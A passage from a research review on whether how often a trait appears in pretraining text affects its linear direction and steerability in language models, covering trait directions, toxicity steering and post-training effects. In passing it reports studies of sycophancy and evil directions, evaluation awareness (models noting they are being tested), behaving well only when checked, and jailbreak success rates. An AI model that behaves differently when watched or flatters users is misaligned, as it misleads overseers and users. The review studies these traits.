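Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found a weaker correlation even between relations. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, they fitted linear maps for 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B and measured faithfulness, which is how often the map gives the same answer as the model. Faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence, 0.57 with the object's frequency and only 0.14 with the subject's. The drop from 0.82 may come partly from the change of measure, because faithfulness can be high when a model gives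 the same answer to almost everything. For the universities people attended, OLMo-3-7B answered "University" for 54 of 91 subjects.

Rohweder and colleagues got a better prediction, with a correlation of 0.74, from what the model associates with a subject before it is given a specific question. They estimated this by checking how highly the right kind of answer ranked after prompts such as "France is known for". The model readily associated countries with their capitals but seldom associated people with their fathers, and the linear map was faithful 87.5% of the time for capitals compared with 7.5% for fathers. The prediction was weaker in some other models, with a correlation of 0.43 in GPT-J.

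Frequency may still matter, since France presumably evokes Paris because so many texts mention them together. But an association's prominence among the model's other associations with the same subject may matter more. For dispositions, the equivalent might be how strongly a character evokes a trait, as Scrooge evokes miserliness. A raw count of "miserly" would be a poor measure of that.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) tested 11 models on 70 relations. The more linear a relation was in the pretrained model, the better the model generalised after further training on a new relation built on it. This remained true after the researchers controlled for how often the subjects appeared in text. If dispositions are similar, it would be better to measure the coherence of a trait's direction than to infer it from a word count.

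### Would trait words pass the threshold?

Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations to future work. They note that language models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't lead to "man" in the way that "France" leads to "Paris". They did test eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, and the correlation between co-occurrence and causality fell to 0.42. This may be partly because co-occurrence is a worse measure of exposure for these relations, since text can teach a model what a historian is without ever putting "historian" next to "researching history".

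Dispositions are even less like facts, because they have no subject and object to count. But suppose a trait needed about as many mentions as a fact does. A word that appears once in ten million tokens, roughly as often as "lickspittle", appears 200,000 times in two trillion. That is 200 times the threshold for OLMo-7B and 50 times the threshold for OLMo-1B. A word would fall below the OLMo-7B threshold of 1,000 mentions only if it appeared less than once in two billion tokens. Nearly every trait with a name in ordinary use would exceed that threshold, including some very obscure ones, so frequency could not explain why some of them steer better than others.

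The weak point of this argument is how it counts mentions. The thresholds are for pairs of terms, and the nearest equivalent for a trait may be a passage that contains both the word and the behaviour it names. If only one in a hundred uses of the word occurs in such a passage, the 200,000 mentions shrink to 2,000, which is enough for OLMo-7B but not for OLMo-1B. In a smaller training set of 20 billion tokens, the word would appear only 2,000 times even if every use counted. The argument also doesn't apply to dispositions that have no common name, such as behaving well only when someone is checking.

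The threshold argument and the theory of limited space also differ on common traits. If there is a threshold, "kind" should have no advantage over "magnanimous" once both are past it. If features compete for space, the more common trait could keep a cleaner direction no matter how much text there is about both. A test would have to compare traits that are all well above the threshold but differ greatly in frequency.

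### Truth and toxicity

Models can also learn linear representations of properties that don't involve a subject-object pair. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) describes a one-layer model that learned a direction separating true statements from false ones, because true statements tended to appear together in its training data, as did false ones. Whether a text had been reliable so far therefore helped the model predict what came next. The model memorised individual facts quickly but took much longer to separate true from false. Dispositions could become linear in the same way, because someone who has just been rude is likely to be rude again. How consistently people in a text keep to a trait might then matter as much as how often the trait appears.

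The experiment that comes closest to studying a disposition is about toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) began with a small transformer that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. They measured a feature's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature. When one group of features was rare in the training data, those features were more entangled than the rest. As Li and colleagues added examples of the rare features, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other features, about 0.8.

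Li and colleagues then pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, with the 4chan share ranging from 0% to 25%. They trained linear classifiers on the activations to detect toxic statements, and these were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the 25% model than in the 0% model. The difference is small but statistically significant (p = 0.0002). The classifiers also did especially well on more of the attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens, in the 25% model. Unlike the counts for facts, this is evidence that changing the training text changes the representation.

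Li and colleagues also steered the models away from toxicity by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads. Without steering, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text grew. With strong steering, toxicity fell and then rose as the share grew. The models trained on moderate amounts of toxic text ended up less toxic than the steered clean model, so their higher starting toxicity can't fully explain why steering reduced their toxicity more.

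This is evidence for both links of the hypothesis, but only for one trait, one small model and one direction of steering. 4chan also differs from ordinary web text in slang, topics and format, and any of these could have made toxic posts easier to recognise. The smallest addition of 4chan was 5% of the training data, a far larger share than any rare disposition is likely to have.

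## When trait directions form in pretraining

If a trait's prevalence in text shapes its direction, directions for common traits should form earlier in pretraining than those for rare ones, because the model sees enough examples sooner. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. The model's developers released checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from the whole run. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 17 checkpoints, the first after 4.2 billion tokens and the last at the end of pretraining, after 6.1 trillion.

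### Extracting directions before a model follows instructions

The persona-vector method involves instructing a model to act out a trait, but a model with no training beyond pretraining only continues text, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave it texts to continue. Each text began by describing a character called Alex, who was malicious in one version and had "a strong ethical compass" in the other. It ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet", and the model wrote up to 64 more tokens. A judge model filtered the continuations as usual, and the researchers computed the direction from the rest. To test the direction, they dropped the description and steered the model on 20 new unfinished sentences.

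This method can find a trait direction only once the model writes well enough to pass the judge. At 4.2 billion tokens the continuations were incoherent for every trait, and at 8.4 billion they were either incoherent or didn't show the trait. Directions may therefore form before the method can detect them.

At 12.6 billion tokens, evil, sycophancy and impoliteness all yielded directions that steered the checkpoint they came from. Moskvoretskii and colleagues put this at 0.22% of pretraining. The table gives the change in the judge's trait score, out of 100, at some of the checkpoints:

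| Tokens seen | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion | +9.7 | +12.1 | +16.9 | no direction |
| 29.4 billion | +20.4 | +17.5 | +11.8 | +2.0 |
| 210 billion | +17.8 | +7.2 | +11.4 | +1.8 |
| 415 billion | +15.6 | +42.5 | +27.1 | +4.7 |
| 2.97 trillion | +17.6 | +13.6 | +25.4 | +8.2 |
| 6.08 trillion | +16.5 | +16.2 | +38.1 | +5.3 |

Random directions of the same size had almost no effect, and the same was true of directions built from the same continuations with shuffled labels, so the early directions reflect the traits. But the scores are noisy. The sycophancy score jumps from 7 to 42 points between neighbouring checkpoints and later falls to 14, so a gap of ten points between two traits or two checkpoints means little.

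Reading tests don't require a model to write fluently. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained linear classifiers on 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B to tell moral sentences from neutral ones, separately for six moral themes such as care and loyalty. Accuracy averaged 51% before pretraining, 73% after 1,000 steps and 97% after 5,000. The relations between the themes also formed early. The average cosine between the six directions rose from 0.06 to 0.34 over the same 5,000 steps, then fell slightly to 0.29 by step 36,000. This result bears only on the first link, because a model can recognise a sentence about loyalty without being loyal, and the study didn't steer the models.

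### How much of the final direction is there at the start?

The earliest trait directions in OLMo-3-7B have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end of pretraining, which is far above chance but not close to a match. Most of the remaining change happens early in pretraining.

A cosine of 0.3 is less of a mismatch than it looks, because there is no single correct direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted the evil direction from the final pretrained model using dialogues and short stories instead of descriptions of Alex. The three directions had cosines below 0.5 with one another, although each could steer text in the other formats. They also produced different kinds of evil. For example, steering with the dialogue direction led to more harm justified by ideals and very little sadism.

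The content of the traits changed during pretraining too. Sadism became more common early on in the continuations used to extract the evil direction. Sycophantic continuations became less likely to avoid a problem by being indirect. In a second model, Apertus-8B, sadism also became more common, but indirectness did not decline.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that early directions still steer the finished assistant, but this is more true of some traits than others. The earliest sycophancy direction raised the assistant's score by 4.7 points, compared with 7.1 for the direction from the end of pretraining. For evil, the figures were 0.09 and 11.3. The effect of 0.09 was statistically significant but too small to notice in the model's answers. The first impoliteness direction to have a significant effect on the assistant came from 2.97 trillion tokens, about halfway through pretraining.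 Directions could therefore steer the checkpoints they came from much earlier in pretraining than they could steer the finished assistant.

Apertus-8B has a different mix of training data, and its earliest available checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining. Evil and impoliteness directions from that checkpoint could already steer it. The sycophancy direction raised the sycophancy score by 8.5 points, which just missed statistical significance. When the researchers steered the finished Apertus assistant, impoliteness directions from before 2.9 trillion tokens added less than 10 points, while later ones added more than 20. Evil directions from every checkpoint had little effect, and the last one added only 4.5 points. The Apertus results support the broad pattern, but they can't confirm that directions form within the first 1% of pretraining because the earliest checkpoint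 comes after that point.

### What post-training suppresses

OLMo-3's post-training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on checkable problems. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the model after each stage, both with a direction extracted from that same model and with the direction from the end of pretraining:

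| Trait | Source of direction | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | same model | +32.3 | +17.2 | +19.4 |
| Evil | pretraining | +24.0 | +12.6 | +11.3 |
| Sycophantic | same model | +41.5 | +26.1 | +20.1 |
| Sycophantic | pretraining | +9.8 | +7.7 | +7.1 |
| Impolite | same model | +2.5 | +17.8 | +20.6 |
| Impolite | pretraining | +20.0 | +10.3 | +9.6 |
| Humorous | same model | +23.3 | +11.0 | +8.6 |
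| Humorous | pretraining | +6.4 | +3.2 | +1.2 |

DPO roughly halves the effect of the pretraining direction for every trait except sycophancy, where the effect falls by only about a fifth. RLVR changes the effect little, apart from a further drop for humour.

Impoliteness is the exception, because its direction from the SFT model hardly works, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute to the polite style of the example answers. Yet the pretraining direction made the same SFT model 20 points ruder. SFT may therefore have made it harder to get good examples of rudeness from the model without removing its capacity to be rude, much as refusals blocked the recipe for evil in gpt-oss-20b. The comparison between the two directions isn't exact, because the researchers added the pretraining direction at a later layer and with a larger coefficient.

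Moskvoretskii and colleagues overstate their results when they write that "post-training only tunes [the persona's] volume". If post-training changed only the persona's strength, the two sycophancy directions should work about equally well on the finished assistant, but the assistant's own direction is almost three times as effective at the same layer and coefficient. Part of that gap may come from the prompts, since one direction comes from stories about Alex and the other from chat answers.

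Other work also finds changes in the representation itself. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moral directions arise in pretraining and that post-training strengthens some and weakens others. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that, even with refusals disabled, models with full safety training produced far fewer harmful answers than expected if refusal were the only barrier. The researchers conclude that this training restructures how a model encodes harmfulness.

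The suppression at DPO isn't universal either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied the direction that separates test-like prompts from ordinary ones. In OLMo-3 7B, the direction after SFT had a cosine of 0.72 with the one from the pretrained model, then barely changed through DPO and later reasoning training (cosines of at least 0.998). Steering towards the test-like side made the model more likely to mention being tested, and in the 7B model this effect grew at every stage. In the 32B model, the effect was strongest after pretraining, weakened after SFT and partly recovered after reasoning training. DPO may mainly suppress traits that its preference data penalise, which probably include malice but not remarks about being tested.

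### Prevalence or simplicity?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the order in which the traits emerge to prevalence and simplicity. In their account, evil levels off by about 12 billion tokens, while humour requires an understanding of context that is still developing in the model. They didn't count how often any of the traits occurs in OLMo-3's training data, which is public, or measure how simple each trait is.

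The order of onset contains very little information. Three of the four traits first yielded a direction at the same checkpoint, so the only difference to explain is humour's later onset. If onset had nothing to do with prevalence or simplicity, humour would still come last one time in four. The effect for evil also doesn't clearly level off at 12 billion tokens. It doubled between 12.6 and 29.4 billion before it stopped rising.

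Humour is also hard to explain by prevalence alone. Jokes are probably more common online than evil as the study defines it, which is actively trying to make people suffer out of malice. If so, prevalence wrongly predicts that the humour direction forms before the evil one, and simplicity has to explain why it forms later. A defender of prevalence could reply that evil acts are common in fiction and news, or that much online humour is too varied to teach a model one way of being funny. We can't settle this without counts of how often each trait appears in the training text.

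The test may account for some of humour's weak response to steering. The researchers steered OLMo-3 towards humour with a coefficient of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the other traits. If the effect grew in proportion to the coefficient, 0.5 would have raised humour by about 9 points at the end of pretraining instead of 5, which would still be the smallest effect of the four traits. The 64-token limit also leaves little room for a joke that needs a set-up. Human raters agreed with the judge model slightly less often about humour (86% to 87% of the time) than about the other traits (90% to 97%).

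Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that humour steers better in Apertus than in OLMo-3, although their detailed tables don't include humour. Humour is presumably about as simple in both models, so something other than simplicity must affect how well it steers. That could be the amount of humour in the training data, but the two models also differ in architecture, tokenizer and training schedule.

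There is another reason to doubt that a lack of examples delayed any of these traits. Even a trait that appears once per million tokens would have appeared about 12,600 times in the first 12.6 billion tokens, well above the thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found for facts. The model may instead have lacked the ability to write a coherent paragraph at that stage, which it needs for every trait, common or rare.

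### Varying the amount of toxic text

An experiment can separate prevalence from simplicity by varying how much text shows a trait while keeping the trait the same. Li and colleagues came closest to this by pretraining OLMo-1B models on clean web text and up to 25% 4chan text. They increased the 4chan share in steps of five percentage points and trained two models at each level.

The toxicity classifiers gained only about a percentage point in average accuracy, but Li and colleagues argue that the accuracy of the best attention heads matters more, because they steered only 30 of the model's 384 heads. They also counted the toxic tokens among the 50 closest to each model's toxicity direction and found about 6 in the clean model and 11 in the model trained with 25% 4chan text. These results suggest that the representation of toxicity became only slightly clearer.

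The steering results are much larger. Li and colleagues measured toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. They also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises when steering damages its general ability to predict language:

| 4chan share | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
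| 0% | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

At every strength, the model with 10% toxic text ends up less toxic than the clean model. But strong steering also raises its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model, so the same nominal strength seems to disturb it more. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 10% model and strong steering of the clean model, which give nearly equal losses of 2.85 and 2.88. On ToxiGen, the 10% model is far less toxic in this comparison (8.2 compared with 19.8), but on Real Toxicity Prompts it has no advantage (14.3 compared with 13.3). Its unsteered toxicity on those prompts was 15 points higher, so steering still reduced its toxicity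 more. Whether toxic text made the model more steerable therefore depends on whether one measures the reduction in toxicity or the final level, and on which prompts one uses.

Adding toxic text to the pretraining data improved steering only up to 10%. Beyond that, toxicity after steering rose again, even though the models kept getting better at identifying toxic statements when asked. Better recognition of the trait therefore no longer came with better control of it, which is a problem for a simple version of the second link.

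Li and colleagues found a similar curve when they trained the models with DPO instead of steering them. Toxicity on ToxiGen after DPO fell from 38.9 in the clean model to 26.9 in the model with 15% toxic text. After SFT, the 15% model again did best, but the improvement was under two points. They also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. With strong steering, 38.5% of attacks succeeded against the 10% model and 46% against the clean one, though with 200 prompts that gap could be chance.

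The researchers added 4chan text to a fixed amount of clean text, so models with a higher share of 4chan text also trained on more tokens in total. The model with the highest share trained on 25.7 billion tokens, compared with 20.1 billion for the clean model.

### Follow-ups and a contrast with knowledge

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They added harmful text rewritten to explain the harm, along with examples of refusals, after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, and trained one model only on safe text. Before post-training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. This agrees with Li and colleagues that removing a bad trait from the data can backfire.

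An earlier start also made safe and harmful text easier to separate in the models' activations, but only slightly unless the researchers inserted a special tag into harmful passages. With the tag, they could guide a model by discarding draft continuations when the model assigned a high probability to the tag coming next. This worked best when the tag had been used from the start, but it selects among outputs rather than steering activations. The study also can't isolate the effect of prevalence, because an earlier start means more of the added text and the tag explicitly labels harmful passages.

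Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on dispositions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats left models durably ignorant of the subject, while filtering toxic text doesn't reliably prevent toxic behaviour. One possible reason is that a model can still learn rudeness from the arguments, sarcasm and quoted insults that remain, but can't work out a laboratory method it has never read. If so, reducing the amount of text about a trait may affect its direction less than the figures for facts suggest.

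### What a causal claim needs

To show that prevalence causes steerability, researchers would have to pretrain the same model several times on corpora that differ only in how much of the text shows one trait. Each corpus should have the same number of tokens, and each passage with the trait should replace one that matches it in topic, style and length. For rudeness, the two passages could be hostile and civil versions of the same forum argument. In some corpora, the trait would have to appear in far less than 5% of the text, to match how rare some traits are in real text.

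To separate prevalence from simplicity, the experiment would need at least one simple trait and one complicated one, each made common in some corpora and rare in others. If prevalence matters, both traits should become easier to steer as they become more common, even if the complicated one is always harder to steer. The researchers would also have to compare steered models at equal loss and report how each one behaved before steering, because extra text about a trait can change a model's default behaviour, as it did in *Alignment Pretraining*.

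Such an experiment is feasible at a small scale. Each of Li and colleagues' pretraining runs took less than 12 hours on 16 GPUs, so testing two traits at five levels of prevalence, with two runs per level for each trait, would require 20 runs and take about ten days on the same hardware.

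## What in the activations predicts that steering will work

If a coherent direction makes a trait easy to steer, researchers should be able to predict how well steering will work from the activations before steering. Several groups have tried this, and their results are the main evidence for the second link of the hypothesis. The groups didn't count how often each behaviour appears in text, so their results don't test the first link.

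In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that steering worked well for some behaviours and often backfired for others. They tested two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, which differ in size, architecture and training data. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Steerability therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour, or on the questions that test it, than on the model. This fits the prevalence hypothesis, since developers train most models on similar web text. But both models answered the same questions, so badly written questions would have lowered measured steerability in both.

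For some behaviours, the questions fell into two groups that responded very differently to steering. For example, the slopes for a set of questions about short-sighted reward seeking formed two clusters. In some other sets, one cluster had negative slopes, so steering worked on one kind of question and had the opposite effect on another.

### Agreement among the examples

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the examples used to compute each steering direction. They used Llama-2-7B-chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions from the collection Tan and colleagues used. For each question, they recorded the activations once with the trait-matching answer filled in and once with the other answer, then subtracted one from the other. Each steering direction was the average of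 250 such differences.

Their measure of agreement is the mean cosine between the individual differences $d_i$ and their average $\bar d$:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d_i \cdot \bar d}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert \bar d\rVert}$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers and three questions gave the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0). Their average is (3, 0), and their cosines with it are 0.95, 0.95 and 1, which average to an agreement of about 0.97. For another behaviour, the differences might be (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−2, 1). Their average is (0.33, 1.33), the cosines are 0.24, 0.97 and 0.22, and the agreement is about 0.48. Steering with this average moves the activations in roughly the right direction for the second question, but in a mostly unrelated direction for the other two.

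Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. About a third of all answers moved the wrong way, but the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

Braun's thesis on the same experiments shows that disagreement also shortens the steering direction, because differences that point in different ways partly cancel. In the example, the individual differences are on average 1.04 times as long as the steering direction for the first behaviour and 2.0 times as long for the second. In the real data, the ratio was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour have the same length, the agreement is one divided by this ratio, so it was probably around 0.5 for the best behaviours and below 0.25 for the worst. Even behaviours that steer well are therefore more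 like the second behaviour in the example than the first. This scatter matters less in a real model, which has thousands of dimensions, because whatever the examples don't share can point in many different directions and average out.

Braun and colleagues didn't rescale their directions to a common length, so low agreement would have reduced the steering effect by shortening the direction, even if the direction had been just as good. The share of answers that moved the wrong way is better evidence, because shortening a small push makes its effect smaller but shouldn't reverse it.

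### Separation along the direction

A second predictor is how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues projected every activation onto that direction, which gives one number per example, and computed the discriminability index:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages of the projected values for examples with and without the trait, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4. For bell-shaped distributions, a cut-off halfway between the averages would misclassify about 2% of examples. With standard deviations of 2, $d'$ is 1 and the cut-off would misclassify 31%.

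The most steerable behaviours had clearly separated groups of activations, while the groups for the least steerable ones overlapped. Separation and agreement were correlated, but differences in topic add noise to separation because it compares all the activations at once. Agreement compares two answers to the same question, so the question's topic largely cancels out.

Braun also trained classifiers to find the direction that best separates the two groups. Along these directions, the activations hardly overlapped, even for behaviours that steered badly. But Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them, and each Llama-2-7B activation has 4,096 dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate two groups, even random ones. The small overlap is therefore weak evidence that the model has a good direction for every behaviour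 and that subtracting averages misses it.

Agreement also depends on the prompts. Braun and colleagues elicited each behaviour with seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The resulting directions were often very different, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but they steered about equally well on average. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others.

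Adding instructions made the examples agree much more, but it didn't improve steering. A likely reason is that all the positive examples then contain the same instruction, so their differences all include the effect of its wording. Agreement can therefore help rank behaviours if the prompts are of the same kind, but a high value doesn't show that the direction is good.

### Signal and noise in six models

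Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used 38 sets of multiple-choice questions, of which 26 concern personas, five truthfulness and seven safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

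The numerator is the squared length of the steering direction $\mu$. The denominator is the sum of the variances of every number in the activations, computed separately for examples with and without the trait and then added together. If the direction has length 3 and each group has a total variance of 6, the ratio is 9/12, or 0.75. If more varied questions doubled both variances but left the direction unchanged, the ratio would fall to 0.375.

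The ratio's correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. Each data point is one set of questions at one layer, so some of this correlation could reflect differences between layers rather than between behaviours. After Bhattarai and Alhanai removed the average effect of each layer, the correlation across all models was still 0.74. For the persona questions alone, which are closest to dispositions, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.81. Agreement among the examples predicted steerability almost as well, but a measure of how many dimensions the differences occupy predicted it poorly.

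The correlation is partly built in, because the steering coefficient multiplies $\mu$, so a longer $\mu$ tends to raise both the ratio and the steerability. This can't be the whole explanation, because on the persona questions the full ratio predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone for every model except Qwen 4B. However, the evidence comes from multiple-choice answers and one way of building directions. Bas and Novak found no link between separation and steering for their 50 behaviours.

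Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations with a known true direction to find out what the signal-to-noise ratio measures. Each activation was the sum of a target feature and 20 to 120 others, and the target was somewhat stronger in one group than in the other. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference between the groups' averages matched the true direction. It correlated more weakly with the number of other active features (−0.33) and almost not at all with the maximum overlap between features (−0.01).

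Every feature in this test was built to have a perfect direction, so a low ratio meant only that the examples hadn't revealed it. So a low ratio for a real trait doesn't prove that the model lacks a direction for it. The test also involved no steering, so it can't show that a well-recovered direction changes behaviour.

Overlap may matter more when researchers already have the right direction. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) studied single features from sparse autoencoders, which come with a direction, so researchers don't have to estimate one from contrasting examples. How crowded a feature's direction was by its neighbours predicted its steerability, and how often the feature was active together with others added little to the prediction. If rare features have more crowded directions, as superposition might suggest, prevalence could affect steering through this crowding.

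### When a model can't yet read the concept

A coherent direction also has to influence later layers. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposed testing this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step directly to the activations at an intermediate layer, skipping the layers in between. Linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which this gives the right next token, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of".

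The idea behind the measure is that the final step is roughly linear. If $C(h)$ stands for the token scores that it produces from activations $h$, then adding a steering direction $d$ gives

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

Steering should therefore work if the direction's own scores, $C(d)$, favour the target token. Billa tested 24 concepts in five models, with two possible answers for each concept. A concept's highest accessibility at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

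These figures include concepts with no accessibility and no steering effect, which are easy to predict. Without them, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two small models but stayed at 0.84 or above in three others. An earlier comparison of concepts that differed in format and number of answers found a correlation of only 0.18, which was not significant, so the measure may not work well for sets of traits as varied as those in most steering studies.

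Billa distinguishes concepts the model doesn't yet represent at a given layer, concepts it represents but the logit lens can't decode, and concepts the logit lens can decode. Steering by subtracting averages should work only for the third group. Geography facts in Gemma-2-2B belong to the second group, because a small neural network recovered every answer from the activations, while the logit lens recovered at most 28%.

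Billa attributes the gap to nonlinear encoding, but part of it may arise because the information is already linear, in directions that later layers have yet to align with the output. With a learned linear correction, the lens read 70% of the geography answers at layer 22, up from 26% without it.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) provides stronger counter-evidence. It studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a task, such as giving the first letter of a word. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, steering with the vector for that task scored 0.96, while the logit lens scored 0.05. For naming capitals in a base Llama model, the scores were 0.88 and 0.06.

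The two results are compatible if the directions have different effects. Billa steered towards particular words, while a function vector triggers a procedure that later layers use to compute the word. A disposition is more like a procedure, since no single token expresses rudeness. Researchers also usually add trait directions around the middle of the model, where the logit lens had zero accuracy for all five of Billa's main concept families in Gemma. Linear accessibility is therefore probably a poor predictor of how well dispositions can be steered.

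Billa also found, as *The Steerable Self* did, that a property can be readable from the activations without being steerable. A trained linear classifier was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) compared models of several sizes at several points in training and found that properties became readable before steering along the same direction had any effect. Increasing the steering strength didn't help where a small push had failed.

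*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, found no correlation (−0.002) between a classifier's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on that question. About 88% of the signal was shared with computation the task needed, and deleting it lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The study compared questions within one problem, so separation in the activations could still predict which of several traits can be steered best.

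### Broad and narrow concepts

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that many apparent steering failures happen because the right settings weren't found. They steered three models towards 20 concepts, including evil, sycophancy and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, and had a judge model score open-ended answers. They searched over every layer and nine coefficients because the best layer differed a lot between concepts. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, had found the best layer very consistent and used one per model.

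When Robertson and colleagues limited this search to the 15 layers where the examples agreed most, the average number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best score fell from 13.7 to 8.2. The best score hardly changed.

To explain why some concepts remained difficult, they introduced concept granularity. They had five pairs of opposed instructions and 100 questions per concept, so they could compare differences from the same question with differences from other questions:

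$$G = \frac{\text{mean cosine between differences from the same question}}{\text{mean cosine between all differences}}$$

If differences from the same question have a mean cosine of 0.6 and all differences have a mean cosine of 0.5, the granularity is 1.2. A high value means that differences from the same question point in similar directions, but that the shared direction varies between questions. A single average is then a compromise between directions that suit different questions.

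Granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best score and 0.44 with the number of trials needed to approach it. The table gives eight of the concepts in two of the models:

| Concept | Granularity, Gemma 3 27B | Best score | Granularity, Llama 3.3 70B | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 0.83 | 92.9 | 0.96 | 93.5 |
| Hallucinating | 0.73 | 91.3 | 1.00 | 84.6 |
| Apathetic | 0.82 | 74.2 | 1.10 | 69.9 |
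| Sycophantic | 0.97 | 84.8 | 1.06 | 67.6 |
| Humorous | 1.01 | 86.6 | 1.12 | 77.5 |
| Evil | 1.02 | 79.8 | 1.19 | 59.9 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 1.06 | 81.9 | 1.20 | 66.1 |
| Numerical | 1.15 | 87.8 | 1.21 | 78.3 |

The scores make steering look more effective than it was, because each is the average of a trait score and a coherence score. A perfectly coherent answer with no trace of the trait would get 50, so 59.9 for evil is a weak result. The coherence score also penalises some traits more than others. When Robertson and colleagues used a prompt instead of steering to make Gemma apathetic, its answers averaged only 46 for coherence, perhaps because an answer that shows no interest in the question looks confused.

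Granularity can also reflect the wording of the instructions, not just how much the direction turns between questions. Half the values for Gemma are below 1, which means that differences from the same question agreed less than differences in general. This can happen because comparisons within a question always involve two different pairs of instructions, while comparisons between questions sometimes involve the same pair. A low value can therefore mean that the wording had a large influence.

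Robertson and colleagues report that specific concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, tend to be more granular and harder to steer than abstract ones. Evil is an exception because it is abstract but fairly granular. Its best score was the lowest of all 20 concepts in two of the three models. Evil is very common in text, so these low scores show that prevalence alone doesn't make a trait easy to steer, though safety training may have contributed to them.

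### What "diffuse" can mean

One could call a trait diffuse if no single direction captures it well, but this could happen for several reasons. Tan and colleagues suggested that each behaviour they couldn't steer might be several behaviours, lack a linear representation, or have had a small or poor dataset. All three would lower the agreement among examples, but only some could result from the trait being rare in text.

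Humour probably covers several behaviours under one name, since a pun and a sarcastic remark have little in common. The model might have a good direction for each, while the average of the two works well for neither. Robertson and colleagues found that the directions for humour and sycophancy depended heavily on the question in all three models. Rarity probably doesn't cause this problem. Common words tend to have more senses than rare ones, so common traits may even have it more often.

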